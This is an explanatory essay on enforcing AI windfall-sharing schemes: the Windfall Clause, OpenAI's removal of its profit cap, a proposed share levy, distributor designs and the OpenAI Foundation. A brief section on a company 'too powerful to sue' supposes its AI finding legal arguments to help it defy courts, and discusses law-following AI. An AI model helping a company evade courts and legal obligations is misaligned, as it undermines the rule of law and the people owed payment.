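Leike looked for real disputes that were nearly as unequal. American states sued the big tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. To match Leike's ratio of a million to one, the tobacco companies would have had to defend themselves for less than $8,000. In 1990, McDonald's sued a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker for libel over some leaflets. They represented themselves and spent about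 £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars. That ratio is closer to Leike's but still well below a thousand to one. Even so, the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the pair had not had a fair trial. Leike concluded that nobody knows whether a legal system would work at a million to one.

The critique drew several replies. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the people due to receive the money would also have trillions of dollars at stake, and could spend heavily on enforcement if they could raise the funds. Brad West, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that a trillion dollars would buy much more than the best available lawyers, since the result would then depend on the judge and the evidence. Paolo Bova, who modelled the Clause's effect on an AI race, expected that an economy with such profits would have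 other very rich parties, including governments, that might pay to enforce the contract, but he wasn't sure they would make it a priority.

O'Keefe was not very persuaded by Leike's critique either. He thought the worst arrangement would be to owe the money to a huge number of individuals, who would struggle to organise a lawsuit. A single distributor would have a strong reason to sue because it would receive all the money recovered.

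These replies address the cost of a trial better than the wording of the contract. A well-funded distributor could hire excellent lawyers in 2040, but those lawyers would have to argue from a contract written in 2027. If that contract had a real gap, the company would win however much the distributor spent.

### Moving the profits out of reach

O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to look for such gaps and tried to close three of them.

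A signatory could avoid the obligation by letting another company in its group earn the profits, as multinationals do to reduce their taxes. The Clause could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. For a long time, American companies could postpone tax on foreign profits by keeping the money abroad, but the Clause need not include that exception.

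A signatory might also pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor could collect. Corporate law prevents this by allowing a company to pay dividends only out of its surplus, after accounting for what it owes. This rule protects the distributor only if the promise is legally binding.

The third escape would be to sell the AI system to a company that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that shareholders would lose from such a sale, because the price would count as profit. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds, leaving shareholders with $1 trillion. If the company sold the system for $2 trillion, the Clause would take two-thirds of that too, leaving shareholders with only $667 billion. They would gain only if the buyer paid more than $3 trillion, and then the distributor would also receive more.

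That argument fails if the price is far below the system's real value and the shareholders have another way to profit. John Bridge, a law student who studied the Clause, gave the example of a large shareholder who believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, when few others know this. The shareholder gets the company to exchange the division for shares in a buyer that hasn't signed the Clause, and the company passes those shares to its own shareholders. If the division seems to be worth $50 billion, the sale triggers no payment under the sample brackets. If the windfall comes, the same people collect it through the buyer, which owes the distributor nothing.

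### What an English court might do

Bridge examined the distributor's legal position in a series of posts, including *England & Wales & Windfalls*. He planned to cover seven jurisdictions but shelved the project in 2023. English law could matter because Google DeepMind is based in London, and other countries with legal systems derived from England's have broadly similar rules on broken contracts.

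The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as reasonably likely to result from a breach. If the loss depends on something that might never have happened, the judge estimates how likely it was and reduces the award to match. The judge awards nothing for a chance that amounts to "remote speculation".

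This rule matters most if a company breaks the contract early. Suppose it secretly sells its best AI system when it has a 10% chance of owing $251 billion a year from 2032. The distributor has lost a claim worth about $133 billion, by the method O'Keefe and colleagues used. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award only about $13 billion, and a judge who found the idea far-fetched would award nothing. Bridge worried that judges would doubt that windfalls would occur until one did, and that the company would hide the technical records the distributor needed. The first worry is weaker now, since the distributor could show a judge what investors pay for AI companies.

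The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. English judges decide case by case whether to grant it, and Bridge found several reasons why they might refuse:

- The Clause promises money, so a judge might consider damages good enough.
- If the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, it could not get an order at all.
- A judge will not make the company break a contract with somebody else who acted in good faith. If an innocent buyer had already bought the AI system, the distributor could probably claim only damages.

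A court could still act against a sham buyer that the same shareholders set up to avoid the obligation. It could also reverse a sale priced far too low in order to cheat a creditor, but the distributor would have to prove what the system was worth and why the company sold it.

American contract law requires both sides to act in good faith, and O'Keefe and colleagues relied on this duty to catch tricks nobody had foreseen. Bridge warned that English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract. Lower courts have recently become more willing to enforce a good-faith duty written into the contract, but the Court of Appeal read one very narrowly. Bridge suggested explaining the Clause's purpose at the start of the contract and banning specific tricks. The company might, for example, have to give a day's notice before exchanging its technology for shares, so that the distributor could ask a judge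 to stop the deal.

A signatory might argue that its own promise was illegal. If AI companies publicly encouraged one another to sign, the British competition authority could treat their promises as an agreement to restrict competition, which would void the promises. Bridge considered this unlikely but worth guarding against, and advised companies not to promote the Clause loudly. Following that advice would make it harder to earn public goodwill and persuade rivals to sign, which are two of the reasons for signing.

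### When breaking the contract is cheaper

Lawyers and economists call it efficient breach when a company breaks a contract because the expected penalty costs less than keeping its word. Bridge argued that a signatory would nearly always be in this position. If *D* is the amount the company owes, *q* the chance that it loses in court, *a* the share of the debt that the court then awards, and *F* the company's legal fees, breaking the contract is cheaper when

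*q* × *a* × *D* + *F* < *D*.

Take the company with $2.4 trillion in profits, which owes $251 billion. If it has a 50% chance of losing, the court would award 40% of the debt, and its fees are $5 billion, the expected cost of refusing to pay is

0.5 × 0.4 × $251 billion + $5 billion ≈ $55 billion.

The company would save about $196 billion on average. Changing the assumptions reduces the saving but seldom removes it.

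| Chance of losing | Share of the debt awarded | Expected cost of refusing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $55 billion |
| 100% | 40% | $105 billion |
| 50% | 100% | $131 billion |
| 99% | 100% | $253 billion |
| 50% | 200% | $256 billion |

If the court awards exactly what the company owes, the company should pay willingly only if its chance of losing is above 98%. If its chance of losing is 50%, it would pay willingly only if the court could award about twice the debt.

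The first row is too pessimistic for a company that has earned its windfall and refuses to pay. Its published accounts would show what it owed, so it would probably lose and have to pay in full. Bridge himself saw no difficulty in claiming payments that were already overdue. The low award is much more realistic if the company sells its AI system before the profits arrive, when nobody can prove how large they will be.

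The formula also leaves out the company's reputation. Breaking a well-known promise to benefit humanity could drive away employees and customers and provoke a punitive tax. In the first example, the company would pay only if it expected these consequences to cost it more than $196 billion. Losses that large are possible for a company with $2.4 trillion in yearly profits, but a company with no serious rivals might worry less about what customers think.

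### Repairing the contract

O'Keefe and Bridge proposed changes to the contract that would make breaking it harder or more expensive.

Bridge's most promising suggestion was to pledge shares instead of cash. English courts often treat shares in a private company as unique because nobody can buy a substitute on the market, so they are more willing to order the company to hand them over. To get the same advantage, a listed company would have to create a special class of stock for the distributor.

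O'Keefe strongly favoured fee shifting, which would make the company pay the distributor's lawyers. In the example above, another $5 billion in fees would hardly affect the company's decision. Fee shifting would mainly raise the company's chance of losing, because the distributor may have almost no money until it wins, and the prospect of recovering fees would help it find good lawyers willing to take the case.

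O'Keefe also wanted to copy the conditions that lenders attach to loans, such as rules on accounting and on where the company may be based. He thought the best option would be to securitise the promise, turning the right to future payments into a financial product that investors can buy. Some American states did something similar with the money tobacco companies owed them. The distributor could raise cash early by selling part of its claim, and the investors who bought it would have a financial interest in the company paying. However, they would also keep some of the money meant for the public.

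The distributor could also take security over the company's AI systems, as a bank does over a house with a mortgage. If that claim were registered, a buyer could not easily say that it knew nothing about the promise. But ordinary lenders might charge the company more if the distributor's claim ranked ahead of theirs. Bridge considered a related idea, a trust that would give the distributor part-ownership of any system capable of producing a windfall, but he thought it would be very hard to prove which systems qualified.

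To deal with sceptical judges, the contract could send disputes about a system's value to a panel of experts, whose decisions English courts rarely overturn. The company would presumably insist on some experts who doubted that AI would ever produce a windfall. Bridge also considered having both sides agree in writing that a windfall was not remote speculation. But he thought a court would probably strike this out as a penalty, because the company could owe enormous damages for breaking a promise that might never have cost it anything.

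American companies could choose Delaware law, which now gives parties unusual freedom to write their own remedies. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) describes how this happened after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in 2022 and then tried to back out. The contract allowed Twitter to claim the premium of about $12 billion promised to its shareholders. A Delaware judge later found such a term to be an unenforceable penalty, and the state legislature responded by allowing penalties in merger agreements. Delaware courts have also become much more willing to order specific performance when a merger agreement calls for it.

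The new law on penalties would not apply to a Windfall Clause, which isn't a merger agreement. Under ordinary contract law, a court would probably refuse to enforce a term that doubled the debt, although, judging by the formula, the penalty would need to be about that large. Delaware courts generally respect what companies agree to, which could still help a distributor that asked for specific performance. But Aggarwal and colleagues think the state has gone too far and want its judges to order performance only when money would be inadequate.

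### How OpenAI's profit cap ended

OpenAI made the best-known promise to share extreme AI profits, a promise that lasted six years. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a business arm in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI (2019) said that the first investors in this arm could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and that the nonprofit would own everything above that. It expected to set lower limits for later investors.

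OpenAI left itself room to change the promise. In the same announcement, it said it might update its implementation "as the world changes" and described its firm commitment as being to its mission. By 2023 OpenAI had reportedly arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would reach about 620 times after ten years and more than 3,800 times after twenty.

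In May 2025 OpenAI planned to remove the cap. Altman said demand for AI was much greater than the company had expected, and that more capital would make it easier to do "normal things companies would do", according to Fortune (2025). In October the business became a public benefit corporation that can pay its investors unlimited returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and said the stake would grow if the company reached a certain valuation.

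Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually returns to its owners. Suppose the limits for all investors and employees had totaled $1 trillion, and the foundation's stake stays the same. If OpenAI returned $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the cap and would now receive $312 billion. If it returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion now. The two arrangements pay the same at about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up most of its claim on returns above $1 trillion in exchange for a share of the returns below it.

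Critics thought this was a terrible exchange. Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. He also quoted the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said the cap already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of the company's cash flows. But the foundation now owns something valuable even if OpenAI never earns a windfall. It plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

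The nonprofit had the most obvious right to object, but its board was carrying out the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could also have gone to court, because her office represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case, that means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings spent a year reviewing the plan with an independent financial adviser and then agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records a similar agreement with that state.

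The two officials did win some concessions for the public. Under pressure from them, OpenAI dropped its initial proposal to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The officials set conditions that kept the nonprofit in charge and strengthened its role in safety, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the cap.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that its leaders had broken a charitable trust. He asked for $150 billion to go to charity and for a court to undo the for-profit structure. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk had three years to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the same limit would protect a Windfall Clause from shareholder lawsuits,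 but in this case it protected the company from someone trying to enforce its promise.

A Windfall Clause would let a distributor outside the company sue to enforce it, which should make the clause harder for the company to abandon. But the company and the distributor could agree to change the contract. After years without receiving any money, the distributor might accept a modest block of shares in place of a distant claim on trillions of dollars.

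### Google and the Giving Pledge

Google followed through on its 2004 pledge of 1%, at least at first. But no outside charity had a contract with the company, and a promise to give the money "in some form" was too vague for a court to enforce easily. Investors could perhaps have sued if the statement had been deliberately false, but few shareholders would sue to make their own company give away more money. Google's pledge also cost far less than a Windfall Clause might, so its record is weak evidence of how a company would behave with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

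The Giving Pledge, launched by Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett, asks billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues describe it as nonbinding. Signers may give the money away in their wills, so for decades nobody can tell whether they have broken the pledge, and no charity can sue if the money never comes. The promises by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth have the same weakness.

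The Founders Pledge, a scheme similar to the Windfall Clause, lets entrepreneurs bind themselves to donate a chosen percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. They make this promise while their shares may still be worth little, just as a company would sign the Windfall Clause before earning the profits it covers.

Even unenforceable promises may have some effect. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies which found that people give more if they commit themselves in advance, partly because giving up money they already have feels like a loss. The same might be true of a company's managers, but those who sign a Windfall Clause may have left by the time it costs anything.

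### Challenging a share levy in court

Congress can tax a company without its consent, and tax authorities can seize property and impose penalties. The company can't escape through a contract's wording, but it can argue that the law is unconstitutional. Profits taxes are constitutionally secure because the Sixteenth Amendment has allowed Congress to tax incomes since 1913. Senator Sanders's 50% share levy is much less certain to survive a challenge.

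The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. An article from The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the levy is outright confiscation and would break this rule. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares. At the value Sanders's office gives the fund, that would cost $7 trillion and defeat the purpose of the bill.

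The obvious defence is that the levy is a tax. Taxes also take property without compensation, and courts have very rarely treated them as takings. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* calls the levy an excise tax, which usually means a tax on an activity or a product. But judges look at what a tax does as well as what Congress calls it. Taking half the ownership and half the votes of a short list of companies looks more like a seizure than a tax of a few percent on every business would.

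Calling the levy a tax raises a second objection. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population, and no workable levy could meet that requirement. If the levy were a $7 trillion direct tax, a state with 1% of the population would have to supply $70 billion of it, even if it had no AI companies.

In 1911, the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. Supporters of Sanders's levy could argue that it likewise falls on the business of selling AI. Opponents would reply that the earlier tax depended on a company's income, while the levy depends on the company's value, which makes it a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* in 2024, the Court upheld a one-time tax on the undistributed profits of certain foreign companies but deliberately left open whether Congress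 may tax wealth. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) also treats the bill's constitutionality as an open question.

The courts might take years to decide, and the fund could have paid out hundreds of billions of dollars by then. If the companies won, the government might have to return the shares or pay for those it had sold. The commission could reduce this risk by spending nothing until the case ended, but families would then wait longer for their money.

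The government could avoid a direct confrontation by pressing companies to hand over shares "voluntarily". According to the article on the legal blog, the Trump administration has obtained stakes in companies including Intel this way. The article says such methods are also open to legal challenge, though less obviously unconstitutional than the levy. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also prefer not to sue.

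### Moving abroad and lobbying for repeal

A company can escape a yearly tax by moving its profits or its headquarters, and the savings from moving add up every year. To escape a one-time share levy, it must leave before the levy takes effect. Once the public owns half the company, it keeps that half even if the company moves to another country, although the public may then have to defend its rights in foreign courts. Roll Call noted that Sanders's bill contains rules against leaving to avoid the levy. A Windfall Clause would also still bind a company that moved abroad, because moving doesn't cancel a contract. O'Keefe's conditions on where a signatory may be based would give the distributor a reason to sue before the company left.

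Leike's argument about loopholes also applies to taxes. His example of what good lawyers can do was the low taxes that big internet companies pay. But a legislature can close a loophole once it finds one, while a distributor would need the company's agreement to change the contract.

The power to change a tax also allows a legislature to repeal it. The American oil windfall tax lasted eight years. Suppose that a tax on AI profits has a 10% chance of repeal in each two-year Congress. The chance that it survives ten Congresses, or twenty years, is

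0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If a windfall is twenty years away, a tax passed now would probably be repealed before the windfall arrived, unless voters defended it. A company can seek repeal in every Congress and needs to succeed only once. Supporters could pass the tax again, but they would then need a majority while the company was at its richest.

### Whether shares are harder to take back

A share levy transfers shares only once, so the public would keep its stake even if Congress later repealed the law. To reverse the levy, Congress would also have to decide what to do with the shares.

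A government that owned shares in AI companies could sell them, as Britain did with its state-owned companies. The public would lose its future dividends and votes, but the Treasury would receive the proceeds. The companies' other shareholders would gain much less from the sale than from the repeal of a tax, unless the government sold its shares cheaply.

Congress could instead cancel the shares. If the public fund owned half of each company, this would double the other owners' stakes and transfer $7 trillion to them, at the value Sanders's office gives the fund. That would amount to taking more than $20,000 from each American and giving it to shareholders, many of whom would have bought their shares after the levy and lost nothing to it. Canceling the shares would be much harder to defend in public than letting a tax expire. But with $7 trillion to gain, the other owners could afford an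 enormous campaign for it.

Shares in a public fund have little constitutional protection against this, because Congress may generally dispose of the government's own property. Shares that belong to individual citizens are safer. Altman's 2021 plan would have given people shares directly, and Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to put AI stock into children's investment accounts. If a later Congress tried to take such shares back, their owners could invoke the Fifth Amendment, which could also be used against Sanders's levy. A charity that had received shares from a company could do the same. But citizens who are free to sell their shares might sell them cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers.

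Sweden's wage-earner funds, which never paid individuals a dividend, were abolished even though they owned shares. A public AI fund would probably be hardest to abolish if it had already paid most voters a dividend for several years. That might be hard for Sanders's fund, since many AI companies make no profit.

A hostile government could also weaken a fund without abolishing it. It could appoint commissioners who never opposed management, or let the companies move their most valuable work into new businesses that the public didn't own. The second method resembles the early sale that Bridge feared, and the public would need the same kind of evidence to stop it.

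### A company too powerful to sue

Everything so far assumes that a company will obey a court that rules against it, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that it always would. A signatory that owed large sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. It might also have better AI than anyone else, which could find legal arguments that no human lawyer would think of.

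O'Keefe and colleagues suggested several precautions. The contract could name courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record of enforcing their decisions. The distributor could own part of the company, and the company could be required to give it access to any AI that would be an advantage in court. But a company willing to ignore a judge could ignore these terms as well. They concluded that the survival of the rule of law was a larger problem than the Clause could solve.

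A tax would not solve it either, because a company that can defy a court can also refuse to pay the tax authorities. Even a public fund with half the votes depends on managers to accept the board's decisions and on courts to remove those who don't.

O'Keefe has worked on a possible safeguard that he calls law-following AI, partly inspired by Leike's critique. If a company's AI systems refused to help it break the law, its managers would find it harder to defy a court, especially if those systems did most of the company's work. Somebody would have to make sure the company couldn't train the systems to behave differently.

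Governments can still force AI companies to obey. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks. Companies also need chips, electricity and data centres, which a state can cut off. A government that acts now can use this power to collect taxes or take shares. The Windfall Clause would require its largest payments only after a company had grown far richer, when courts and governments might find it hardest to enforce them.

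## Who would decide how the money is spent, and for whom

If a company earned $2.4 trillion in a year, it would owe $251 billion under the Windfall Clause's sample brackets. Someone would then have to decide whether to spend that money on mosquito nets in Nigeria, research into Alzheimer's disease or a small payment to everyone alive. Under the Clause, the distributor would decide, whereas a legislature decides how to spend tax revenue. At the OpenAI Foundation, the largest charity to come out of the AI boom so far, the directors decide, and nearly all of them also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

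### Four tests for a distributor

O’Keefe and colleagues left the design of the distributor for later but listed four criteria for judging any design: effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and acceptance by companies.

Effectiveness is how much good each dollar does. People disagree about what counts as good, so the distributor might focus more narrowly on reducing harm from AI, such as unemployment. Accountability means stopping powerful people from steering the money towards their own interests. Managers might have to publish their reasons for large decisions and get a second person to approve every payment. Legitimacy requires that everyone have some voice in the spending, since the Clause is supposed to benefit everyone. People might elect some of the managers or be able to challenge them in court. Companies also have to find the design acceptable, because they can refuse to sign.

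A distributor that did well on one test could easily do badly on another. GiveWell, a group that ranks charities by evidence, has found that preventing malaria and treating intestinal worms do more good per dollar than handing out cash. A distributor that considered only effectiveness would therefore spend most of its money in the poorest countries and almost nothing on an American or a Pole who had lost a job to AI. To keep those people's support, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested guaranteeing each country a fixed amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. If half of the $251 billion were divided by population, each country would get about $15 per resident.

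### Following $251 billion through three designs

An appendix to the 2020 report sketches three possible distributors.

| | Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Windfall Trust | AI for Good Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the money | Experts in fields such as public health and economics | Trustees | An oversight body that finances specialist teams |
| Where the money goes | Projects that improve lives the most per dollar | Everyone alive, as equal beneficiaries | Uses of AI that advance the United Nations' development goals |
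| What the company gets | Publicity from successful projects | Goodwill, and perhaps an offer to buy the company | Publicity, and perhaps seats on the oversight body |

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would work like a very large grantmaking charity. Its managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also limit how much any one country received, so that a government would gain little by bribing one manager.

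Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest, borrowing an idea from the law professor Geoffrey Manne, that the fund's charter could give an outside party the right to inspect the fund's work and take it to court. OpenAI's restructuring shows why that right might matter, because the attorneys general agreed not to object and Elon Musk sued too late.

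The Windfall Trust is the easiest design to explain, but it would give each person very little. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, $251 billion comes to about $30 each. A company right at the threshold would owe $10.8 billion, or $1.30 per person, which might be less than the cost of sending each payment. The trustees could invest the money until the sums were larger.

They could also give up on equal shares. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they received the whole $251 billion, each would get around $314 a year, or 86 cents a day, which would buy more in a poor country than in a rich one. The organisation now developing the trust plans to pay the poorest first.

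Any beneficiary could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties, but few would go to court over $30, and billions of beneficiaries would struggle to organise a joint lawsuit.

In the AI for Good Fund, an oversight body would divide the money among teams called pods. One might work on health and another on infrastructure, and each could hire researchers, collect data or buy computing power. The oversight body would monitor the pods and close those that did badly. A pod could tackle unemployment by paying people for useful work that no business would pay for, such as helping in their communities.

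A company could donate its own AI services to a pod that asked for them and subtract their value from what it owed. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the public would accept this more readily than pods paying the company for the services. But the contract would need a rule for pricing the donations. If a company normally charged $100 billion for computing time that cost it $20 billion to supply, deducting the full price would save it $80 billion.

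### How much influence the company should have

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to keep powerful interests from controlling how the windfall was spent, but they also suggested giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. A company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful interests in the world, so the distributor would have to give it some influence without letting it take control.

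Publicity is probably the safest thing to offer the company. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund could send it photographs and reports from projects, or require grant recipients to mention where the money came from. Even this carries a risk, because a monopoly with grateful charities in every country would be harder to regulate. The 2020 report suggests that organisations paid from the windfall could help resist the monopoly's lobbying, but an organisation that depends on a company's profits has a good reason not to oppose that company.

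The Windfall Trust might offer to buy the donor company or some of its assets, which would return part of the donated money to the company's investors. The public would get something valuable in exchange, but the trust would have less to spend on people in need.

Companies with seats on the oversight body of the AI for Good Fund would have a direct vote. They would serve alongside governments, development experts and elected representatives, and their knowledge of AI would be useful. A few company seats might do little harm if company representatives stayed out of decisions about buying their own products. But companies could ask for more because signing is voluntary, whereas a government can collect taxes without offering taxpayers special seats on a budget committee.

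### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its latest tax filing shows that it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, put the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026.

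The foundation has given away a tiny part of this, although its giving has grown quickly. OpenAI granted $7.5 million in 2024, and the foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned at the end of that year. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

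Fortune (2026) noted that the foundation had set no time frame for its $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, a term that covers biosecurity and the safety of AI models. At its 2026 pace of approving grants, the foundation would need almost 17 years to reach $25 billion.

American private foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets each year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity. If it did, the foundation would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, based on the value in the tax filing. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the OpenAI Foundation's first round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

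That criticism was a little harsh when Howard made it in January, because the foundation had begun 2025 with only $14 million on hand and can't pay a hospital in shares of a private company. It could sell some of its stock, and a public offering would make that easier. Selling ordinary shares wouldn't necessarily weaken its power to appoint the company's directors, which comes from a separate class of stock. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the foundation to spread its investments in case AI stocks crash. A lack of cash becomes a weaker excuse for slow giving the longer the foundation waits.

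### Who controls the foundation

The foundation's directors choose their own successors, as the boards of many American charities do. They also appoint the company's directors, and have mostly appointed themselves. In its September review, Not For Private Gain found that only Zico Kolter sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second such director within a year of the October 2025 restructuring. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board to help oversee safety. His appointment would fulfil that promise if he stayed off the company's board.

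The overlap creates conflicts over spending. Suppose a group that campaigns for strict limits on chatbots for children applies for a grant. The foundation wants to fund research on how AI affects children, so the application might fit its goals. But a director who also has duties to the company would know that a successful campaign could reduce the company's sales.

Some of the foundation's senior staff also came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the AI resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, a former vice president, leads the work with charities. The head of disease research, Jacob Trefethen, came from another funder, Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants. In September the foundation still had no chief executive.

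Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was a corporate social responsibility programme whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Others compared it with the foundations created when California's nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s. The state required the insurers to preserve their charitable assets, and the resulting foundations had boards separate from the companies.

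OpenAI considers the foundation's close connection to the company an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, shows that a charity can own a successful business and give generously. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

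The evidence on whether OpenAI uses its money to silence critics is mixed. PICO California, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 with no unusual restrictions and planned to keep pressing the foundation. But during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, to look for links to him. Nonprofit leaders saw this as intimidation.

The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", but nobody outside the foundation can make it serve the whole world. In *Supporting Communities*, it announced $50 million in grants to 163 nonprofits, all in the United States. Research on Alzheimer's could help people anywhere, and the foundation has also published work on AI forecasts for small farmers. The directors can choose any mix of these.

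### The case for letting donors choose

The political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy, because they let rich people direct public affairs without answering to voters. Because of tax breaks, everyone else helps pay for these choices. Reich still thought foundations could be useful for trying risky ideas that might take decades to work. Foundations can wait that long because they don't face elections, whereas politicians seldom get credit for such projects before the next vote.

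The argument is stronger for some private control over AI money than for control by the company that earned it. An independent distributor could take the same risks and also help people who have no vote in the country that collects the taxes.

A government that answers to voters can put an urgent need at home, such as support for people who have lost their jobs, ahead of a donor's favourite cause. But politicians may also abandon a long-term plan, as they have in Alaska.

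### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. The state created the fund in 1976 to save part of its oil income, and it is now worth more than $80 billion. Jay Hammond, the governor at the time, hoped that people who received the dividend would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it.

State law sets the dividend by a formula. If *I* is the fund's total realised income over the past five years and *N* is the number of eligible residents, the dividend is roughly

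0.5 × 0.21 × *I* ÷ *N*.

Using five years of income smooths out good and bad years in the markets. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive $3,500.

In 2016 the state stopped following the formula. Oil prices had collapsed, and Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax to make up for lost oil revenue. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it.

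| Year | Dividend | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | The first payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | The legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The legislature, which added $662 for energy costs while oil prices were high |
| 2023 | $1,312 | The legislature |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The legislature |

The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the first one, which was worth about $3,300 in 2025 money. Under a 2018 law, the state can take about 5% of the fund's average value each year, but the law doesn't set how much of that goes to dividends. In 2025, less than a fifth went to dividends, and most of the rest paid for public services.

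The dividend was popular throughout. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends, but he never persuaded the legislature to return to the formula. When the alternatives became an income tax or fewer teachers, legislators found it easier to cut the dividend.

Poorer residents lost the most relative to their income. In 2016, economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage compared ways to close the state's deficit and found that cutting the dividend would take a larger share of income from poor families than any of the taxes they considered. An equal payment is worth much more to a poor family, so losing it hurts more.

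Hammond's plan protected the fund itself, which has kept growing. Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature from spending the principal, but it does not protect the dividend.

### Congress and the 5%

The dividend in the Sanders bill would be just as exposed, because Congress would decide each year how to spend the 5% payout and could choose services over payments. The release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says only that the money "could provide" the $1,000 a person, and Congress would be free to pay less. With a yearly federal deficit of about $1.8 trillion, it would have plenty of other uses for the $350 billion.

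With equal payments, officials don't have to decide who deserves help, and everyone can see whether the money has arrived. A family of four would get about $4,100, which would add nearly 14% to an income of $30,000 but only 1.4% to an income of $300,000. However, a person who had lost a job to AI would receive no more than one whose salary had doubled because of it. O'Keefe and colleagues made the same objection to spending a windfall entirely on a basic income, and added that people who receive cash are unlikely to pay for enough public goods, such as medical research that anyone can use.

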